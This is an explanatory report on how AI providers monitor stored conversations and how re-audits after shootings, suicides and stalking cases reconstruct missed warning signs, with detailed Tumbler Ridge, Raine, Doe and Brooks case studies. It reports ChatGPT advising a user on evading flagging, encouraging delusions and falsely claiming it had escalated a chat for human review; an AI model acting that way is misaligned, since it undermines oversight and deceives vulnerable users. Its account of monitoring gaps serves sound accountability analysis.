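# Re-auditing stored AI conversations after a harmful incident

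## What a re-audit is and how conversations are monitored

A re-audit is a second review of stored conversations with an AI system, prompted by the discovery of a harm such as a shooting, a suicide, a fraud or a break-in to a computer network. The reviewer may be the provider (the company that runs the AI model and holds the logs), a court, or an outside researcher working from whatever a family or the police can supply. The reviewer reads transcripts, the stored records of conversations. Re-audits also cover agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An agent's transcript includes its tool calls and, where the provider kept it, its written reasoning.

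In each re-audit, the question is roughly what was visible before the harm, to whom, and under which rule. The rule is easy to overlook. Whether anyone failed by not acting on a message about wanting to hurt someone depends on what the provider's rules required at the time, however damning the message looks after an attack. A signal is something in a transcript that, under a stated rule, should have led to a flag, a review or a report to the authorities. A missed signal is one that was present at the time but did not lead to the required step. A disturbing message that no rule covered is not a missed signal, though it may be an excellent reason to write a new rule.

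Outsiders usually start with less material than the provider has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator of an agent incident needs: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. It notes that public incident databases usually lack sensitive items such as the agent's reasoning because they depend on voluntary reports. A provider's disclosure can also be incomplete. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which the defence lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the accused man's queries without ChatGPT's replies. For a chatbot, a full file would also include the automated scores, the reviewers' decisions and the text of the rules in force at the time.

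### From a stored message to a police report

A provider can re-audit only the conversations it has stored, and what it stores depends on the kind of customer. For people who use the ordinary apps, the provider generally has the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it already retains inputs and outputs on its consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI never offered zero retention on consumer ChatGPT plans. Businesses that connect their own software to a model have more choice. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of their traffic for a limited period, containing prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs, but OpenAI then makes them responsible for policing their own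 users.

Next, an automated system called a monitoring classifier scores messages, conversations or agent actions for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what happens after scoring, and covers classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files). According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation each, and several can run at once during a conversation.

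Monitoring does not cover every conversation. Anthropic ran an experimental classifier for nuclear-weapons content on only a percentage of Claude traffic. The classifier also flagged some conversations that staff later judged benign, including some prompted by news from the Middle East. In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitors "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

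It also matters whether the classifier scores messages singly or together. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. To find such patterns in certain high-risk uses, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses each account's summaries together. A re-auditor who finds a low score on a message therefore still has to check whether any system analysed it alongside the user's other messages from around that time.

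When an item's score passes a threshold, the system flags it for possible review. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes this stage more concretely than most. It says its classifiers assign each piece of harmful content a severity level, and further algorithms check how often such content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Staff then confirm or correct the result, but Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring. Lowering the threshold catches more real warning signs but also sends more innocent conversations to reviewers.

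A person may not read every flagged item. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that trained personnel assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and that they can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated six days later, states that its team "may review flagged content", so a re-audit cannot assume that anyone read a flagged conversation. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes staff who prioritise and queue human reviews, so some items wait. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Where Anthropic now requires business customers of its most capable models to accept storage, it records each time staff access the data in a log that reviewers cannot alter.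 Anthropic adopted this safeguard for privacy, but the log should also show a re-auditor who opened a conversation and when.

Action against the account is usually mild. OpenAI says it typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. Anthropic can also add instructions to the model mid-conversation to steer its answers, so a sudden change of tone in a transcript may be the result of a classifier. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A warning, a block or an ended chat in the log therefore doesn't prove that a person read the conversation.

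The last step is referral, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI investigates the more serious cases further, using structured criteria, and notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, means and timing. The threshold for notifying police is much higher than the threshold for a ban. OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police, as Turki (2026) recounts in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. Child sexual abuse material is handled differently because US law requires providers to report it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Referrals over planned violence, which the company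 makes at its own judgement, came to a little over 200 in the third quarter.

For business customers, full alerts may go to the customer rather than the AI company. Under a system that OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for patterns across related interactions. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Anthropic's system, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sends flags directly to the customer without requiring review by Anthropic staff. If such a deployment later led to harm, the people who could have foreseen it might be the customer's own staff, such as a bank's security team.

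### Four points at which a signal can be lost

The steps above can fail in four places. The examples are invented.

1. The provider never stored the message, or never linked it to the person. (A man types his plan into a shop's chatbot, and the shop's contract rules out storage.)
2. The provider stored the message, but no classifier flagged it. (Over three weeks a woman asks about sedatives, her former husband's shifts and his spare key, and every question scores low.)
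3. A classifier flagged the message, but no person read it. (A threat against a teacher enters the queue on Friday, and the attack comes on Sunday.)
4. A person read the message and judged it below the bar. (A reviewer reads a violent fantasy with no place or date in it, bans the account and does not call the police.)

These failures leave different traces. If the text was not stored, the provider has no copy, though one may survive on the user's phone or in the customer's own systems. A failure to link is harder to spot because the text is stored under another account, as when a banned user signs up again with a new address. An unflagged message is still stored, along with its low score if the provider kept scores. If nobody read a flag, the records should show the flag but no access after it. If a reviewer judged a message to be below the threshold, there is a record of the decision and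 perhaps of the reviewer's reasons.

The remedies differ as well. More reviewers will not help with a message that was never flagged, and a better classifier may make a slow queue slower. A message judged below the bar may not be a missed signal. If the reviewer applied the rule correctly, the fault lies with the rule, or with nobody because the text did not support a stronger judgement. One account can also contain several failures, such as a message flagged and dismissed in May and a far worse one in July that scored low, so it is safer to sort signals into the four groups than to sort people.

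### Counting what monitoring catches and misses

Take a million conversations in which 200 contain a true signal. The counts are again invented.

| | Signal present | No signal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 997,950 | 998,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is how common the signal is in the whole population, here 200 in a million, or 0.02%. The 50 signals that the classifier did not flag are false negatives. Recall is the share of all signals that the monitoring caught, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 150 of 2,000, or 7.5%.

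A reviewer in this example dismisses more than nine flags for every one that matters because the base rate is low, even though the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 500 harmless conversations. If true signals were ten times rarer and the classifier worked equally well, it would catch 15 of 20 and still raise about 1,850 false alarms, so the positive predictive value would drop to 0.8%. The 50 misses are among 998,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have about a 95% chance of containing none, so estimating misses requires a better method than simple random sampling.

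The base rate of harm is separate from this one, because a signal is a breach of a rule about text, while harm is something a person goes on to do. If the 200 signals come from 200 people and one of them later attacks somebody, the signal has a positive predictive value of 0.5% for an attack. Because a re-audit starts from that one person, it is easy to overlook the other 199.

No one can fill in such a table for a real chatbot from published figures. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals but, as Rijo points out, not the number of users or conversations behind them. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing its number of account bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

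### Four kinds of re-audit

After most public tragedies, the re-audit covers one person's account. Done well, it reconstructs what the person wrote, which messages were flagged, whether a reviewer opened them, and which rule applied that week. It can show at which of the four points a signal was lost. It provides almost no evidence about how well the monitoring works overall, because the auditors chose the account because harm followed, and even a system with 95% recall misses some people, as does one with 5% recall. It also can't show how many other people wrote much the same things and hurt no one.

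A provider that has changed its rules can apply the new ones to its old flags. For example, if it lowers its threshold for calling the police, it can review the accounts it flagged or banned under the old rule and identify those it would now refer. In the invented example, this means reviewing 2,000 conversations instead of a million, and it may still be in time to prevent harm. The review produces a count of decisions that would change, but this does not prove the old decisions wrong, since most of the people concerned may have done nothing since. It also misses the 50 signals that no classifier flagged.

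A search of stored transcripts can find some of the harmful conversations that monitoring missed. Investigators describe the known case, scan a large body of transcripts for others like it, and check the hits. The number they find is a minimum, because a search tool that resembles the original classifier will probably miss the same things, and no tool can find text that the provider has deleted or never had. The best-documented searches covered AI agents' runs in internal testing, not customers' conversations, so their hit rates do not apply to a consumer chatbot.

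In a backtest, an investigator runs a present-day monitor on the transcript of a past incident to see whether the monitor would have caught it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes such tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, alongside audits of current traffic. That work also concerns agents inside the company. A backtest shows clearly whether the monitor catches one incident, and a set of them gives a rough estimate of its recall on known incidents. However, engineers may have tuned the monitor with those incidents in mind, which makes the result look better than it should. And since every transcript in the test ended badly, the test doesn't measure how many harmless ones the monitor would flag. Measuring that requires running the monitor on ordinary traffic as well and counting the alarms.

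## The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content and had not told the police. Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI. The rest comes from people who are suing the company and from journalists, one of whom has read much of what she wrote. The internal records of the ban do not appear to be public.

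### The flag, the review and the ban

The most useful document is a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. It is a company's account of its own conduct, written to a government that was considering new laws, but it is fairly specific. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policies and shut the account. It did not tell the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Associated Press, in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), quoted the company's label for the violation, "furtherance of violent activities".

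The system flagged the first account, people read it, and the company judged it to be below the bar for a referral. The signal was therefore lost at the last of the four possible points, not at the classifier. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged the account sooner, but it would not have changed the company's decision.

In April, Mother Jones (2026) reported that a group of the company's staff had debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that some of the safety staff wanted to tell the police. Their disagreement deserves more weight than most of what people have concluded since, because they did not know what would happen. Hindsight bias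 (the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened) therefore cannot explain their view.

Whether they were right depends on OpenAI's own rule. Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The closest public text to that rule is a policy summary that OpenAI posted in August 2025, two months after the ban. Under that summary, a small team reviews cases of users planning to harm others, can ban accounts, and "may" refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. However bad the messages were, the first account contains a missed signal in the strict sense only if they met a rule of that kind and someone decided that they did not.

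### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account and kept talking to the chatbot. OpenAI had a system meant to catch people who sign up again after losing an account for violent activities, but it did not catch her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after she was publicly named as the perpetrator, and that it then passed the account to the police.

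The dates around the attack are known only roughly. On 11 February, OpenAI officials met a British Columbia government representative to discuss opening a Canadian office, a meeting they had scheduled before the shooting. The company began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) the next day, according to CBC reporting cited by Mother Jones. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a police spokesman later confirmed only that the company had reached out "after the incident".

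This failure was different from the one in June. OpenAI had stored the messages but had not connected them to a person it had already banned. It found the account once it had a name to look for, so something in its records could probably be matched to that name, though O'Leary did not explain how the company made the connection. The conversations also contained a clue. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary of later reporting by Mark Follman of Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT, from the new account, what had happened to the old one. A system for catching repeat offenders might pick up a remark about an earlier ban that a classifier for violence would probably miss.

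The missing link mattered because reviewers have little to go on when a violent fantasy comes from an unknown user, but the same text looks much more serious from someone banned a few months earlier for similar material. The ban helped create the gap by closing the one account that OpenAI knew to watch. A specialist in threat assessment (the work of judging whether a person who has caused alarm is likely to turn violent) told Mother Jones that people often get round bans and carry on. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

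It is still unclear whether something else also went wrong with the second account. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged that account and, if so, what anyone did about it, but the company declined to answer. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was not aware of the account until after the shooting. That makes it unlikely that a reviewer had read the messages and known whose they were. A flag could still have gone unread, or a reviewer could have seen one item from an apparently new user and moved on. If the classifiers flagged nothing over those months, the case does include a classifier miss, in the second account.

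### The old test and the looser one

O'Leary also wrote in the letter that, under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. This statement made headlines in Canada. The messages had not changed, so the difference lies in the rule or in how strictly people apply it. OpenAI has never published the full criteria, but its descriptions of them over ten months can be compared.

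| Period | How OpenAI described the test | Where the wording appears |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, described in February 2026 | "credible and imminent planning" | O'Leary |
| August 2025 | may refer an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Mother Jones |
| February 2026 | "imminent and credible risk", even where the user does not discuss target, means and timing | O'Leary |
| April 2026 | notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Bond |

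The important change is from planning to risk. A reviewer can look for signs of planning in the text, such as a named school, a weapon or a date. Judging whether a person is a risk takes more evidence than a conversation supplies, which is presumably why OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Someone who writes at length about killing people but never mentions a place or a day would probably not have met the old test but could meet the new one. Every version includes the word "imminent", so the looser test is still narrow on paper. How narrow it is in practice depends on how reviewers recognise imminence in a text without a date.

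O'Leary's statement that the account would now qualify is a small, weak re-audit. The people who made the new judgement knew that the user had killed eight people. They also made it under pressure, two days after a meeting with four Canadian ministers who said afterwards that they were "disappointed". OpenAI has not described any blinded review, in which staff who did not know the outcome read the June messages mixed in with those of other banned users. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI's policy had changed, but not that a reviewer using the new criteria in June 2025 would have alerted the police.

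### Before the attack or after it

OpenAI may have changed its criteria only after the shooting, having learned from it. But if it changed them earlier, it already had a record of a banned user whom it would have reported to the police under the new criteria.

The evidence favours the second version, though all of it comes from OpenAI. On 26 February, sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that the company had partnered with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which suggests that this work began before the attack. She also wrote that the referral protocol had changed in "the past several months". Global News took this to mean that the company had acted before the attack. It asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and reported no answer.

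The timing of the change is somewhat uncertain. O'Leary roughly dated the work with experts, but not the change that dropped the need for a target, means and timing. In late February OpenAI also said that it regularly reviews its referral criteria and was doing so then, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, so some of the loosening may have come in the fortnight after the shooting. In April, Mother Jones referred to changes that the company says it made after Tumbler Ridge. Most likely, OpenAI began to relax the test between the June ban and the attack, probably after the August summary, and kept adjusting it afterwards. A dated copy of the reviewers' instructions would settle the matter, but none seems to be public.

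On that reading, the new rule applied only to what the classifiers flagged afterwards, and the old decisions stood. The second account would then have been active for some time under the looser test, so its later messages could have qualified for a referral when Van Rootselaar wrote them, if somebody had read them.

### Whether a referral would have helped

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that the attack "could have been prevented". Follman's April article is rightly more cautious, because the police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and at one point they had confiscated guns from the house and later returned them (the authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack). She had also been hospitalised involuntarily. Officers might have treated a report from OpenAI as one more item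 in an already long file.

The opposite argument, that the history makes a referral look more useful, is at least as good. OpenAI saw violent text but knew nothing about the fire, the hospital or the guns, while the police knew about those but had not seen the text. Officers who received a referral would have had something to compare it with. Threat assessment is meant to combine such information, and the practitioners Follman interviewed describe a long history of shootings in which several people each knew something and nobody shared it. But Michael German, a former FBI agent, points out in the same article that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have mishandled plenty of good reports. Re-reading transcripts cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what a particular police detachment would have done in the summer of 2025.

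### The promise to re-read old flags

On 4 March 2026 Solomon spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Afterwards the minister said Altman had agreed to his request that OpenAI apply its new standards retroactively. Solomon said OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP any that met the new standards for police referral. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the two men had discussed stronger referral criteria but did not specifically confirm the retroactive review, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

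A day later, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the reassessment would cover every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. Solomon told her publication that, according to Altman, the reassessment was already under way. OpenAI would not comment. The public evidence for the promise is therefore one minister's account of a private call.

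Nine months later, OpenAI appears not to have published any results, including how many accounts it re-read or how many decisions it reversed. There is also no sign that it gave these figures in testimony to Canada's Parliament. It may have done the work privately and sent names to the RCMP, or it may have done very little. Altman had also agreed to give Solomon a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia later alleged in court that the company never delivered its promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), but the province is OpenAI's opponent in that litigation.

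The silence is a pity, because this is the only re-audit in the case that could have reached other people in time. The flags from the year before March 2026 would include Van Rootselaar's first account. If OpenAI had run the same re-audit when it first lowered its threshold, and had done so before February, her name should have come up while she was alive. Her second account would have come up only if a classifier had flagged it. This seems a strong argument for routinely reviewing old flags whenever a provider lowers its threshold.

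The method has a problem, though, because it tests for *imminent* risk using messages that are up to a year old. A reviewer could ask whether the risk looked imminent when the user wrote the message, but most of these users have not been violent since, so the police would receive outdated reports about them. The reviewer could instead ask whether the user is dangerous now, but the old messages can't show that on their own. OpenAI would need to find out what the user did next, including on any new account, and would face the same problem of linking accounts that it failed to solve here. Neither Solomon nor OpenAI seems to have explained which question the review was supposed to answer.

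### The lawsuits and who made the decision

Altman apologised to the town in a public letter in April, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own suit in California.

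The complaints dispute the core of OpenAI's account of June 2025. According to one of the April suits, the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the conversations, found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Lehane is not a defendant, but the complaint of Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, attributes the decision to him or someone in his chain of command, with Altman's approval. Her lawyers make that claim "on information and belief", which means that she believes it to be true but does not claim to know it first-hand.

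Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. The statements Bond quotes do not address the other part of the allegation, that the investigators recommended a referral. Based on the Journal's reporting, some people at OpenAI probably did support one.

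Even if the plaintiffs' account is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken its old rule. The phrase they attribute to the investigators contains "credible" but not "imminent", and OpenAI says its test required both. An investigator could have found the threat credible, wanted to tell the police anyway, and lost the argument to someone who read the rule literally. Or a manager worried about headlines could have used the "imminent" requirement as an excuse. The user's transcript would be the same in both cases. Only the decision record could distinguish them, by showing who recommended what, who signed it off, and what reasons they wrote down at the time.

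The courts may not get that far. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits. By November it was arguing that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. If the court accepts the motions, the cases could end without any finding about June 2025.

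### The conversations themselves

For seven months after the attack, almost nobody outside OpenAI and the police had read the chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share them with the province. The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI then asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour, not whether OpenAI should have called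 the police.

Follman published the first account of what the conversations contained in Mother Jones on 24 September, and the Canadian outlet The Tyee republished his reporting on 3 November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). He had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history from both accounts and spoken to people with knowledge of the matter. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Follman found discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. ChatGPT refused some requests, fulfilled others, and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged again. In her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, she asked what times of day school shootings happen. In late November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice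 on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed another media report alleging that the chatbot had given practical advice about weapons in the months before the shooting.

This is terrible to read and easy to misuse as evidence about the June decision. The reviewers had only the first account, as it stood in June 2025, when OpenAI decided against a referral. The exchanges on the day of the attack took place eight months later. They are relevant to the second account, the failure to link it, and what the classifiers did or did not flag that winter. Anyone judging the reviewers has to consider only the transcript up to the ban.

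Outsiders may soon be able to examine the conversations themselves. Owen (2026) reported on 5 December 2026, in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, that US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had ordered them made public over the objections of OpenAI and Altman. Most of the redactions are to be removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). According to these reports, the order concerns the messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. The scores, the reviewers' notes and the reviewers' instructions are separate records. Without them, readers can see what was visible in June 2025 but not which rule OpenAI's staff thought they were applying.

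## Re-audits by families, researchers and courts

Most re-audits by people outside the provider start with the conversation but not the provider's internal records. The Tumbler Ridge order will leave its readers in the same position. Typically, parents find the conversations on their child's phone, or a user exports his own history, and a lawyer or researcher then has one person's log, often nearly complete. They can use it to reconstruct the conversation in detail, but they usually have to infer what the provider's monitoring did.

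### The scores in the Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system gave every message and image a probability score for self-harm and other categories. It alleges that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

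Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, so the total depends on a fairly low threshold. A reviewer who saw only the messages above 90% would have seen 23 in seven months, which is still a lot for one teenager. Weekly flags grew by roughly the same factor as Adam's total use, which the Raines say elsewhere in the complaint rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The share of his messages that drew a flag may therefore hardly have changed, and a monitor that tracked only that share might not have detected the increase. The weekly count seems the better measure for someone at risk of suicide, since 20 such messages in a week are alarming however many other messages he sent.

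In March and April Adam uploaded photographs of injuries, which the Raines say OpenAI's image recognition identified correctly. The last photograph, sent hours before he died, showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm, even though ChatGPT's replies in that conversation referred openly to what he was preparing to do. Any classifier that scores a picture without the surrounding conversation could easily produce such a score.

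The complaint presents the scores as ones OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but the passage listing them does not explain how the family obtained them. Tech Policy Press quoted the same figures from the original complaint, which the Raines filed before a court would normally have made OpenAI produce internal records. The Raines attribute the zero to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to score text and images themselves. It seems quite likely that somebody working for the family ran Adam's log through that tool after his death. If so, the figures are a backtest, which shows how one of OpenAI's tools scores the messages in retrospect but not how the live system scored them or whether it raised any flags.

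OpenAI also does not appear to have published its rule for reviewing flagged messages. The Raines argue mostly that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end these conversations, since ChatGPT could refuse to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. They also allege that in February 2025 the company took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". That instruction to the model doesn't oblige a person to read a flag. If the live system did flag the 377 messages, the failure came afterward, because nobody read the flags or nobody acted on them. Calling each message a missed signal would still require knowing OpenAI's review rule.

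OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that a full reading of the chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI pointed to his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes the answer as a general denial, which disputes every allegation at once. None of these accounts mentions a specific challenge to the moderation figures.

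Both sides' counts could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and give harmful answers in between. The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, six times as many as the 213 in Adam's, but that total presumably includes any replies urging him to call a crisis line, so it doesn't show how many replies were harmful.

OpenAI's main defence concerns what caused Adam's death, whereas a re-audit examines what someone could have seen in his messages. If Adam had been suicidal for years, that may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but the warning signs in his messages would still have been just as worth acting on. OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted selective portions of the transcripts. The public cannot currently check either side's reading against the whole log, because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

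### An account that a reviewer restored

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that the chatbot fed his delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, according to the complaint, a safety team member reviewed the account, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored it. The Decoder reports that, according to the suit, the chat logs included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of specific targets.

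If Doe is right, the classifier caught this account and a human reviewer then restored it, whereas the reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case at least upheld the ban. She alleges that the account contained those conversations, but that doesn't mean the reviewer opened them. The label on the flag may also have mattered. A reviewer who was checking whether the man wanted to build a mass-casualty weapon could honestly have answered no and restored the account without considering whether he was stalking anybody. As with the June 2025 decision on Van Rootselaar, only OpenAI's own record could settle what the reviewer read and considered.

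Doe sent OpenAI a formal abuse notice in November. According to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*, the company replied that what she described was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, never followed up. By then OpenAI had both an old flag on the man's account and a new complaint from the former partner who was at risk. Either could have been false, but together they were much harder to dismiss. Someone could have connected them by looking up the account's history, without a better classifier. Police arrested the man in January 2026, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, and the four felony charges against him included assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats.

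Doe's lawyers filed the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency court order, on 10 April. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving the man access to its products and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts, as Van Rootselaar did to get around her ban. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but, the lawyers say, refused the other requests. They also accuse the company of withholding information the chats may contain about plans to harm Doe and others. A judge ordered that the account stay blocked, which gives Doe some protection while the case continues, but did not rule on the August review.

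### What a court can add

A court, unlike a family acting alone, can make a company produce its scores, notes and rules, and can let lawyers question the reviewer under oath. But cases reach that stage slowly, and many never do. Early rulings address whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed several claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind a role-play chatbot app, after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Her opinion quotes some of his last exchanges with the chatbot, and readers could easily mistake those quotations for findings. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) points out that such a ruling does not determine that the alleged facts are true.

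A settlement can end the inquiry even earlier. In a Colorado suit against the same company, the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, so a court might never examine that log in detail. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. That inquiry could go further, because the judge could order the same internal records for many accounts and find out whether flags went unread in all of them or only some.

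### Allan Brooks's million words

Researchers can work faster than courts when a user hands over the log willingly. Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, spent about three weeks believing that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. ChatGPT encouraged him through more than a million words of conversation. He had no history of mental illness, and he stopped believing this with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the full log and published an analysis in October 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his analysis.

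Anyone who re-audits from a transcript alone risks believing a chatbot's false statements about how the conversation was handled. Adler found that after Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". These claims were false. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years but was still unsure enough to ask the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability. A lawyer reading the same transcript might well have concluded that the chat had been flagged several times.

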